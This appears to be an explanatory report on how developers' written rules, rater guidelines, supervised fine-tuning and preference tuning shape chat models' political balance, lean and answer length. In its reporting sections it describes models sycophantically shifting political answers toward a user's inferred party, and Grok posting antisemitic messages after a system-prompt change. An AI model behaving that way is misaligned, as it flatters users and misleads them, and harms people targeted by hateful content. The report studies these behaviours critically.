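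One of the example answers in that version closely resembles the four paragraphs on the minimum wage at the start of this report. The user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer has one paragraph on public revenue and fairness, another on investment and capital flight, and a final sentence about weighing revenue, economic impact and values. It is about 135 words long and doesn't choose a side. A developer who trains a model to imitate examples like this one, or to score well with a grader who has read them, is directly training it to give balanced answers.

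OpenAI also tried to stop the model from balancing everything. The approved answer to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports is "Yes, of course they should!", and calling the question complex breaks the rule. When asked about disputed history such as Tiananmen Square, the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre and mention Chinese censorship, without presenting the Chinese government's silence as a second perspective. Refusing to discuss a polarizing event also breaks the rules, because OpenAI regards refusal as a way of pushing an agenda.

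The rules differ in how easily a user can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the model may drop a "guideline" when the context suggests that the user would prefer something else. Most rules about tone and style are guidelines, but objectivity is a "user-level" default, which only an explicit instruction can override. The model may therefore answer slang with slang, but it shouldn't give conservative answers just because a user sounds conservative. OpenAI has also promised not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

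OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the text, may accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and can't cover every situation. A model may also learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in other situations.

The first reason can't explain much for politics. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of its current models. The objectivity rule was two years old when the *Washington Post* tested GPT-5.5. Even in the rerun without a system prompt, 34% of the answers gave only one side. The rule is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence of what its training achieved.

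The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, organizes its rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity among its firmer rules. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

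*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes an example of how this is meant to work. A user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges defer to government agencies. The approved answer reports what supporters and critics argue. The rejected one says that the court's conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs. Thezvi agrees with the verdict but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This example is fairly easy too, and a harder one would be a question on which the evidence favours one party's position but many voters disagree.

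### How Anthropic turns a sentence into a reward

Anthropic has used a different method since early 2024, writing short first-person descriptions of character traits and using reinforcement learning to reward answers that match them more closely. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to provide information or discuss different perspectives on abortion, gun control, immigration and similar topics without taking sides.

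The second of these traits is close to a definition of a balanced answer. The first concerns political lean, so a model could satisfy it with a vague answer or one that gives only facts both parties accept. A third trait goes beyond both by having the model avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". Taken literally, this could discourage the persuasive essays that Anthropic now wants Claude to write for most viewpoints on request. The company describes the method as experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

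Anthropic explained how a trait becomes a reward in *Claude's Character*, a post from June 2024. The process has four steps:

1. The model writes a range of messages that users might send and that bear on the trait, such as questions about gun control.
2. The model reads the traits and writes several different answers to each message.
3. The model ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
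4. Anthropic trains a reward model on those rankings, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

People write the traits and check the results, but they don't have to compare individual answers. The mathematics is the same as in ordinary RLHF, but the comparisons come from one model that is given the written rule, rather than from many people with their own opinions.

This can make the preference for balance much stronger. Suppose the judge picks the balanced answer over either one-sided answer 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score difference of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. In the earlier example, an evenly split pool of raters picked the balanced answer 58% of the time, a difference of 0.34. If the reference model writes the balanced answer and each one-sided answer a third of the time, the ideal policy at β = 1 would write the balanced answer 90% of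 the time with the judge and 41% of the time with the pool.

The 95% figure is invented, and Anthropic hasn't published the real one. But AI judges seem to apply a political standard more consistently than people. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, two Claude models gave the same verdict on 94% of cases, while human graders on a similar task agreed 85% of the time. However, if a consistent judge rates a mildly liberal answer as neutral, it will repeat that error every time, and there are no conservative raters to object.

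Similarly, OpenAI was working in 2024 on ways for models to learn directly from its Model Spec. One later technique, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about the text of the rules before it answers.

Anthropic also puts rules in Claude's system prompt, which it can change in a day without retraining the model. As of November 2025, Anthropic used the prompt to ask Claude to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terminology, avoid unsolicited opinions, and present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morality. Anthropic found that the system prompt can make a substantial difference, although Claude sometimes fails to follow it.

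The prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps. Businesses that build products on Claude can leave it out or ask for a different political stance. Researchers who connect to the model directly also usually test it without the prompt, so they see mainly the effects of training. In the rerun of the *Post* test, 9% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers gave only left-leaning arguments when it had no system prompt. Most of its balance in that test must have come from training, although the result doesn't separate the effect of the traits from that of the rest of the training.

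Anthropic has since included the same aim in the constitution on which it now bases much of Claude's training. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people of all political views and normally doesn't share their own.

### Models trained under no rule or a different one

If written rules produce much of the balance, models trained without them should state opinions more readily. Anthropic's early models offer a partial test. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) used large sets of questions written by a language model to test models trained with different amounts of RLHF. More RLHF made the models express stronger political views, notably on gun rights and immigration.

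The raters who helped train Anthropic's early assistants had little guidance on neutrality or length. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how raters chose the more helpful answer in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. The researchers deliberately let the raters decide, for the most part, what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The political result therefore came from training that relied largely on raters' own judgment, about two years before Anthropic began to reward neutrality as a trait.

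This result shows that RLHF doesn't automatically make a model politically reticent, but it is only limited evidence that balance needs a rule. The test questions asked for a yes or a no, which left no room for balance. A model could have leaned further left on them and still set out both sides when a user asked about gun control in ordinary conversation. Nobody trained a second version with the same raters and an instruction to stay neutral, so the effect of the missing rule is unknown.

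xAI, which makes Grok, gave its raters a different kind of instruction. In February 2025 *Business Insider* reported on internal documents for the company's "tutors", the employees who write and rate training answers. The documents told tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" as sources of bias. They also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless the user brought them up, including racism and political activism. OpenAI's published guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, whereas these documents named the beliefs of one side as the problem.

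xAI's system prompts were different too. In July 2025 the company told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. It removed the second instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X.

Grok's answers in the 2026 tests look like those of a model with different rules. It seldom gave both sides in the *Post* test, and in the Swedish test it was much more conservative than the other models on some issues. But xAI may have changed its instructions since 2025, and Grok's data and training methods also differ from its rivals'. DeepSeek's model gave both sides even less often than Grok, so a model can give one-sided answers without an instruction to look for "woke ideology".

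Adding an instruction to an otherwise unchanged model can separate the instruction's effect from these other differences. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) did this in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*. About 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all of the leading models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people rated them as more neutral. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

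A one-off instruction was therefore enough to make answers more neutral, without new ratings or changes to the model, so the models were capable of more neutrality than the developers' existing rules had achieved. The study measured how slanted the answers seemed to readers, not whether they covered both sides.

### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for such a judgment or can readily see that it is there. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideological dogma.

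This requirement is looser than one for balanced answers. A model that declined to discuss the minimum wage would arguably meet it, and a model that argued for one side whenever a user asked it to might as well. Under the order, companies can also show compliance by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 guidance to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documentation about each model from its supplier.

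OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias within four months of the order. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article on OpenAI's test, suggests the timing may not be a coincidence, since the federal government is the technology industry's biggest customer. That is plausible, because the order invites companies to provide published evaluations, among other things. Anthropic's post doesn't mention the order, and says the company wants neutrality out of respect for users' independence.

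The order may explain when the companies published these tests, but it can't explain why their models balance political answers, because by then OpenAI's instructions to reviewers were three years old and Anthropic had been rewarding the relevant traits for more than a year.

Companies' public statements about neutrality seem to change with the political situation. In January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, OpenAI removed a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper about the US economy. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was trying to "streamline" the paper and pointed out that the Model Spec, which OpenAI used to guide its models, still emphasized objectivity.

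### Rules about length

OpenAI's early instructions partly support the view that developers intended their models' political balance but not their long answers. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, told their contractors that a helpful answer should not be overly long or rambling, or repeat information from the question. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it said that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Those trainers may not have had the same instructions, but if they did, the instructions were not enough to change that preference.

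OpenAI's Model Spec is less favourable to brevity. In the October 2025 version, the rule on length listed "competing considerations". The model should be thorough, detailed and educational, and should finish tedious tasks without complaint. It should also avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, since developers usually pay by the token. The rule set no target length and didn't rank these considerations.

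The worked examples push in both directions as well:

| User's request | Approved answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | One sentence naming Paris | Background on France before naming Paris |
| Number of piano tuners in Chicago | An estimate, then the assumptions behind it | The estimate alone |
| All the weeks between two dates five months apart | The full list | An offer to count the weeks instead of listing them |
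| Whether tall people should be allowed to play sports | A one-line yes | A discussion of differing perspectives |

In the second example, a correct and direct answer breaks the rules because it is too short. A rater who studied these examples would learn to penalize both padding and missing explanations. Padding is often harder to identify, since the rater has to decide whether the user learns anything from each extra sentence.

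The rules favoured longer answers on politics. OpenAI asked for more detail on complicated topics and wherever a subject needed "nuance or sensitivity", and for shorter replies to casual chat and simple factual questions. A question about the minimum wage would call for more detail. Under the objectivity rule, the model was also meant to give the strongest argument for each significant view, which adds length. Short answers were still acceptable in some cases. In one approved reply, 19 words long, to a user who asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the model says it has no opinion, offers to present different perspectives and asks why the user wants to know.

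Anthropic's instructions for Claude 3 also called for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. These rules therefore support only part of the claim that verbosity was unintended. Under them, a paragraph is clearly too long an answer to the question of who wrote *1984*, but several paragraphs about tax policy are acceptable if they are informative.

GPT-5's YapBench results roughly match this division for simple factual questions, where it added almost no extra text. They match less well for vague messages. Under the 2024 Spec, the model was supposed to ask a clarifying question when a request was markedly unclear, but GPT-5 wrote far more than it needed to. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 added nearly a thousand characters to its answers to simple factual questions, which would not have complied with a rule like OpenAI's.

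Some instructions lengthened answers because early chat models made fewer mistakes on hard problems if they wrote out their working before the answer. OpenAI's rules, for example, allowed a model without hidden reasoning to produce something like "an inner monologue". Newer models do this work in hidden reasoning, and OpenAI says they learn it through reinforcement learning without needing instructions to do so. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company removed outdated guidance for models without hidden reasoning.

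According to the same notes, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected more content flags, which mark potentially problematic text. OpenAI didn't say whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers, or whether the change in length caused the flags. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, in which a length penalty made a small model overconfident, suggests that side effects from adjusting length are at least possible.

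In the October 2026 version, OpenAI dropped most of this advice. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences, and that users' feedback and context are the evidence of what they prefer. Length now depends more on what users seem to like, although written policy still governs balance. If the feedback consists mostly of choices between two answers, it could bring back the problem OpenAI described in 2022, because people still tended to pick the longer answer in Scale AI's comparisons. Complaints about long-windedness would instead favor shorter answers.

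OpenAI hasn't left length entirely to users, however. GPT-6 would give more concise answers on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, according to a notice from the day the new Spec came out, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change.

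## Which training stage adds the balance, and what it leaves in place

People can follow a neutrality rule when they write example answers for SFT, and people or AI judges can apply it again when they compare answers for preference tuning. Comparing a model before and after each stage can show where the balance appears, though most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### One model before and after tuning

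In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and to the Instruct model, which Meta tuned from the base model for chat. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about history, science or everyday subjects.

The base model completed the political sentences in partisan voices, but not always from the same side. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people, and that abortion access should be a right. When a sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model described the Foundation from the outside. The Instruct model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and began a list of arguments for and against. Tam reports that the Instruct model produced neutral text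 with several perspectives on all 84 prompts.

Part of this contrast comes from the format. A chat model treats an unfinished sentence as a request for information, while a base model continues it in the voice of whoever might have written it. The base model therefore has no single political position for tuning to remove.

Tuning may also have taught the model a more general habit of listing options, which would probably extend to topics like abortion. Tam included a sentence about the best way to cook a steak as a non-political comparison. The base model said to sear the steak and finish it in the oven, while the Instruct model first called the question a matter of personal preference and then listed several methods, though Tam describes the two answers as similar.

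Meta tuned the Instruct model with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer trains it on the best one. Meta avoided PPO and similar reinforcement learning algorithms because it found them less stable and harder to scale. So balance can arise without them, though it may still depend on preferences, since DPO trains on them directly. Tam had only the first and last versions of the model to compare, so Tam couldn't tell which of the three methods produced the balance.

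### The partisan signal inside the tuned model

Tam also examined how the two models represent politics internally. At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. In earlier work, Tam had trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads such numbers, to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. It used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and learned a weight for each number. A text's partisan score is the weighted sum:

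partisan score = h · ω

Here h is the list of numbers at layer 18 and ω is the list of weights. Positive scores indicate Republican text. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican's higher about 94% of the time. The table shows the scores for the 84 prompts.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
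| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The range narrowed more than fourfold, but it depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation prompt, which scored almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single prompt, still fell by more than two-thirds.

The narrowing is harder to interpret. Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. Tuning may also have made the model represent all the prompts more similarly. When Tam broke the numbers at layer 18 into 32,768 possible features, the base model used 706 of them across the 84 prompts and the Instruct model used 244. Five features seemed to represent partisan talking points, such as attacks on President Biden. Some of these were active in the base model, but none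 were in the Instruct model on any prompt. The labels are rough, because one of the five was also active on prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

The Instruct model's average score is on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. About two-thirds of that average is a constant that reflects the congressional tweets. The feature that added most to the rest represents a formal style with numbered points and cited sources. That style was more common in the Republican tweets, so a probe can score text as Republican because of its style rather than its politics.

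Tam then tested whether the partisan features could still influence the text, by adding a feature's direction to each model's internal numbers as it wrote. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes were a joke. The Instruct model still wrote about them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from influencing the text.

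The connection may be weak rather than "severed." In Tam's earlier experiments, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction could reverse the stance of its answers. The pushes along single features were much weaker, changing the partisan score by less than 1.5 at the highest setting, compared with 12 for the whole direction.

The evidence that the partisan information survives is better, because the probe could separate the two parties using the tuned model's activations. A useful chat model needs that information to summarize both parties' arguments or write for one side on request.

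Tam studied one small model, and others may work differently. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) found a similar pattern for a different bias in a larger model, OLMo 2 32B. They asked it to judge factual claims on social media while varying the poster's job. The job could be identified from the model's internal numbers equally well at every stage of training. In the base model, a lower-status job made the answer "true" slightly more likely, but after SFT it made "false" slightly more likely. Tuning had changed how the model used the information, though the effect on its judgments was under one percentage point.

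AlDahoul and Zaki also compared two models that different developers had tuned from the same Llama base. Only the one tuned with the Tulu 3 recipe, an openly published training method, became more suspicious of lower-status posters. The bias therefore came from that recipe rather than from tuning in general, although the comparison can't show whether the recipe's data or its algorithms caused it.

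### Example answers against preference pairs

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues come closest to measuring political balance stage by stage. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, along the way. They asked checkpoints 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The neutral label can include refusals and vague answers as well as balanced ones.

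The researchers tried two sets of example answers for SFT. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers, and 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. The difference came from the example answers, because the base model and training objective were the same.

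Bhatia and colleagues then did preference tuning on UltraFeedback. The table shows how the neutral share changed, in percentage points. SimPO is the variant of DPO that averages over tokens.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal, but all nine are decreases, some of them fairly large, so preference tuning made the models less neutral on this dataset.

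They suggest that preference tuning changed stances so little because the two answers in a pair usually took similar positions. The answers differed mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. That would also help explain why preference tuning can lengthen answers without making them more balanced, since the raters' choices provide some information about length and very little about political stance.

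Preference tuning can change a model's stance if the preferred and rejected answers differ clearly enough. In one experiment, researchers generated answers for and against a position on each of 9,453 prompts and marked the supportive ones as preferred. DPO then raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO had almost no effect, probably because the KL penalty kept the model close to its SFT version.

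Preference pairs can also favour neutrality directly. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes using DPO to train a model to take no stance. A judge model labelled 45% of the trained model's answers neutral on one set of prompts and 96% on another. The paper is about flattery rather than politics, but it suggests that comparisons chosen for neutrality, like those in Anthropic's trait training, could add much more balance than ordinary ratings do.

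The WildChat experiment shows how the new model became neutral, but not how GPT-3.5, which wrote the example answers, did. GPT-3.5 wrote them after OpenAI had tuned it, and OpenAI's instructions told ChatGPT's reviewers to avoid taking sides on controversial topics. A new model can therefore pick up balance from SFT even if the original model acquired it from human ratings.

### Indirect advice at each stage

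A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three models released this way, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 8B, to find out when sycophancy appears. On three benchmarks, the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned ones. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

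The study did not test political balance. One benchmark included political questions, but it measured how often a model sided with the user. The researchers discarded answers without a clear stance, which would exclude most balanced ones.

Their measure of indirectness, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to avoid direct guidance, is more relevant. The researchers used 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had found the writer at fault.

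| Model and prompts | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, advice | 20% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo 3, advice | 35% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Tulu 3, advice | 31% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3, Reddit posts | 4% | 73% | 69% | 70% |
| OLMo 3, Reddit posts | 8% | 66% | 84% | 87% |
| Tulu 3, Reddit posts | 7% | 67% | 83% | 83% |

People answering the same prompts were indirect 19% of the time on the advice questions and 4% of the time on the Reddit posts. Most of the models' increase in indirectness had happened by the end of SFT. DPO added another 16 to 18 points for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 on the Reddit posts, where a direct answer would usually tell the writers they had behaved badly.

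The base figures exaggerate the jump at SFT, because many of the base models' answers were incoherent. Among the base OLMo 3's coherent answers to the advice questions, 59% were already indirect. SmolLM3 also had extra training on reasoning before SFT, so its increase may have begun then. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty as with WildChat, which is that commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning wrote much of the SFT data.

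The stage that matters can also vary with the behaviour. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much more often models agreed with a claim when the user had taken a position on it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that difference rose most sharply at DPO, from 19 to 42 points.

A Google DeepMind team applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that their results on safety tests were remarkably similar to those of the finished models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more often than any other model in the *Washington Post*'s test, but the team didn't test whether the SFT-only version does the same. They also cautioned against applying their findings to other model families.

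### When answers get longer

Published checkpoints could also show at which training stage answers get longer. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists base, SFT, DPO and final versions of models in three sizes, so anyone could ask them all the same questions and count the words in their answers. But no one seems to have published such a count, or a comparable measurement of political balance, for Tulu 3, OLMo 3 or SmolLM3.

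For OLMo 3, a count would partly measure its developers' efforts to control length. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they prepared versions of the DPO data with different limits on answer length and weighed performance against length when choosing a model. They considered length again when choosing the final version after reinforcement learning.

The older experiments on WebGPT and Tulu 2 show more clearly that preference tuning can lengthen answers, because they measured the increase in length from models already trained with SFT. A comparison with a base model would be less informative, because a base model may not answer the question or may keep writing after answering it.

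### How training makes one perspective the default

SFT and preference tuning can both make one perspective dominate a model's answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each offering two reasonable actions that reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another.

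All three methods made the favoured side dominant when the prompt didn't ask for a perspective. Models trained with SFT chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to topics left out of training and to answers in the models' own words. Longer training and a weaker KL penalty both strengthened it.

The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. They usually failed because they didn't recognize which action matched the requested perspective, and few of the failures looked like refusals. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and changed their default only a little.

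If the training data consistently favour balanced answers, the same process could make balance the default, whichever method the developer uses. Dierking and colleagues didn't test this, and they say their experiments aren't meant to represent commercial models. Those models can still argue for one side, perhaps because developers also train them to do so on request, as OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required.

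### Political leans in the training text

A model can learn to present both sides and still lean towards one, as GPT-5.5 often did in the rerun of the *Post* test. Some of that lean may come from its training text.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples of training text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most of the neutral text wasn't about politics.

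| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training data | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the example answers for SFT. The researchers also asked the models to agree or disagree with statements from European voting guides, and compared their positions on eight policy issues with those in the data. The correlation was 0.92 between OLMo 3's base model and its main pre-training data, and 0.96 between the SFT model and the SFT data.

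Ceron and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show that the data caused the lean. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The positions in the different pre-training datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so answers that matched one dataset would match almost any of them.

OLMo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions, but other studies of base models found different results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models were often fairly neutral and tuned ones leaned further left. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found base models somewhat right-leaning. These differences may come partly from the tests. Base models often don't follow the instructions in a survey question, and if their answers are close to random, they will look neutral.

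### Leans that appear during tuning

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) trace the lean in models' answers about conflicts between countries to tuning. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from the United States, France and China. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model must say which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order, then measured how strongly each model favoured one country over another.

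The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Tuning moved six of the seven models in the direction one might expect from the developer's home country. The Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. However, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, and Qwen was the only model that ended up strongly favouring China.

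The paper's title attributes the change to people, but comparing only the first and last versions can't separate the effect of human raters from that of example answers or written rules. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may have had leans their test didn't reveal. Because the models had to name a country, the results don't show whether Qwen would favour China in an ordinary answer about a war.

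A reward model can lean politically even when its training data contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three public reward models trained on human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

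They then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using data on general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. In MIT News' *Study*, one example of a true statement is that the British Museum is in London. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on four datasets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the models scored left-leaning statements higher. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

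The cause is still unclear, and there are several possible explanations:

- Some political content may have remained in the factual data. The researchers found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed what they found before training.
- True statements and left-leaning ones may share a writing style. A simple model that looked only at short sequences of words showed the same lean on one of the four datasets, but no clear match on the others.
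- The models may have learned to associate truth with left-leaning views during pre-training. In the data used for Pythia, left-leaning documents were about two and a half times as common as right-leaning ones. Yoon Kim, an MIT professor who wasn't involved in the study, suggested that language models store concepts in a tangled form, so training on one can affect another.
- The test statements may themselves be uneven. GPT-3.5 wrote them, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.
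- Left-leaning statements may be closer to established facts on some topics. That could explain the lean on climate change, but it fits less well with the strong lean on labour unions. On taxes, both kinds of reward model preferred the right-leaning statements.

On the minimum wage, the published estimates imply that the reward models trained on facts scored the two sides almost equally, while those trained on human preferences gave the left's side clearly higher scores.

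The results from Fulay and colleagues suggest how balance and a left lean could coexist in a chat model. A reward model might score a balanced answer above both one-sided answers, and the left-leaning answer above the right-leaning one. Training on those scores would produce mostly balanced answers, but more of the rest would lean left than right. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this, since their pairs included no balanced answers and they didn't use the reward models to train a chat model.

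### Why later training may not remove a lean

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning a model on evenly split data removes its political lean. They used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B leans ranging from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained the copies further on various mixtures of the two parties' answers.

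A second round of SFT could remove any of the leans if the parties' shares in the new data were close to equal. DPO on evenly split data left each model close to where it had started. DPO corrected a strong lean only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. Methods that included GRPO couldn't remove the lean from some starting models with any data mixture.

The formula for the ideal policy helps explain the DPO result. If half the comparisons favour each party's answer, the two answers get equal rewards. The exponential then multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so the model keeps its previous odds between them. Evenly split raters may therefore add no new lean, but they leave any existing lean in place.

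In these experiments, a model with no political lean matched each party's answers equally often. It still had to choose a side on every question, so removing a model's lean didn't make each answer balanced.

The lean researchers measure may also depend on who the model assumes is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, all of which leaned left by default. When the prompt came from a conservative Republican, their answers moved to the right. Models that leaned further left tended to move more, with a correlation of 0.80. The paper argues that the models were adapting to the person asking, and that this adaptation also explains part of their default lean. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because there were only six models and those furthest to the left had the most room to move right.

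Tam raises a related concern that when a tuned model still represents partisanship internally, inferring a user's party during a conversation could be enough to bring back partisan answers. Under OpenAI's October 2026 rules, its models should not tailor political answers to a user's inferred party.

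## Whether balance needs length, and when a balanced answer says little

A reward for length could make political answers more balanced even if no rater cared about balance. Suppose 60% of a reference model's answers about the minimum wage give both sides, and these are on average 50 tokens longer than the one-sided answers, with the same spread of lengths. With the earlier reward of 0.002 per token and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a two-sided answer by exp(0.002 × 50 / 0.1), or 2.7, which raises the two-sided share from 60% to 80%. A length penalty of the same size would lower the share from 60% to 36%.

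The one relevant experiment suggests the opposite. When Bhatia and colleagues preference-tuned models on UltraFeedback, where the preferred answers tend to be longer, the models became less neutral. But their neutral label also covered refusals and vague replies, which are often short, so a preference for length could have lowered measured neutrality by making those replies less common. The calculation also assumes that two-sided answers are longer, which isn't always true.

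### How many words two sides need

A model needs about twice as many words to explain two arguments as fully as it would explain one, but it can also keep the length the same and say less about each. Stray and colleagues aimed for about 150 words in both their balanced and their one-sided answers, and Gemini usually fitted both sides into the *Washington Post*'s 30 words.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that answers presenting every reasonable view tend to become "quite verbose". Such answers can overload the reader and may include irrelevant material just to cover every position. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

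*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) offers weak evidence on length. All the models it tested wrote slightly longer answers about political figures whom most of the models described as accused of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a human rights violation. The paper suggests that models may elaborate to offset sensitive content. But there is also more to say about a politician who has faced serious accusations, and the comparison didn't count how many sides each answer gave.

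### What happens under a length limit

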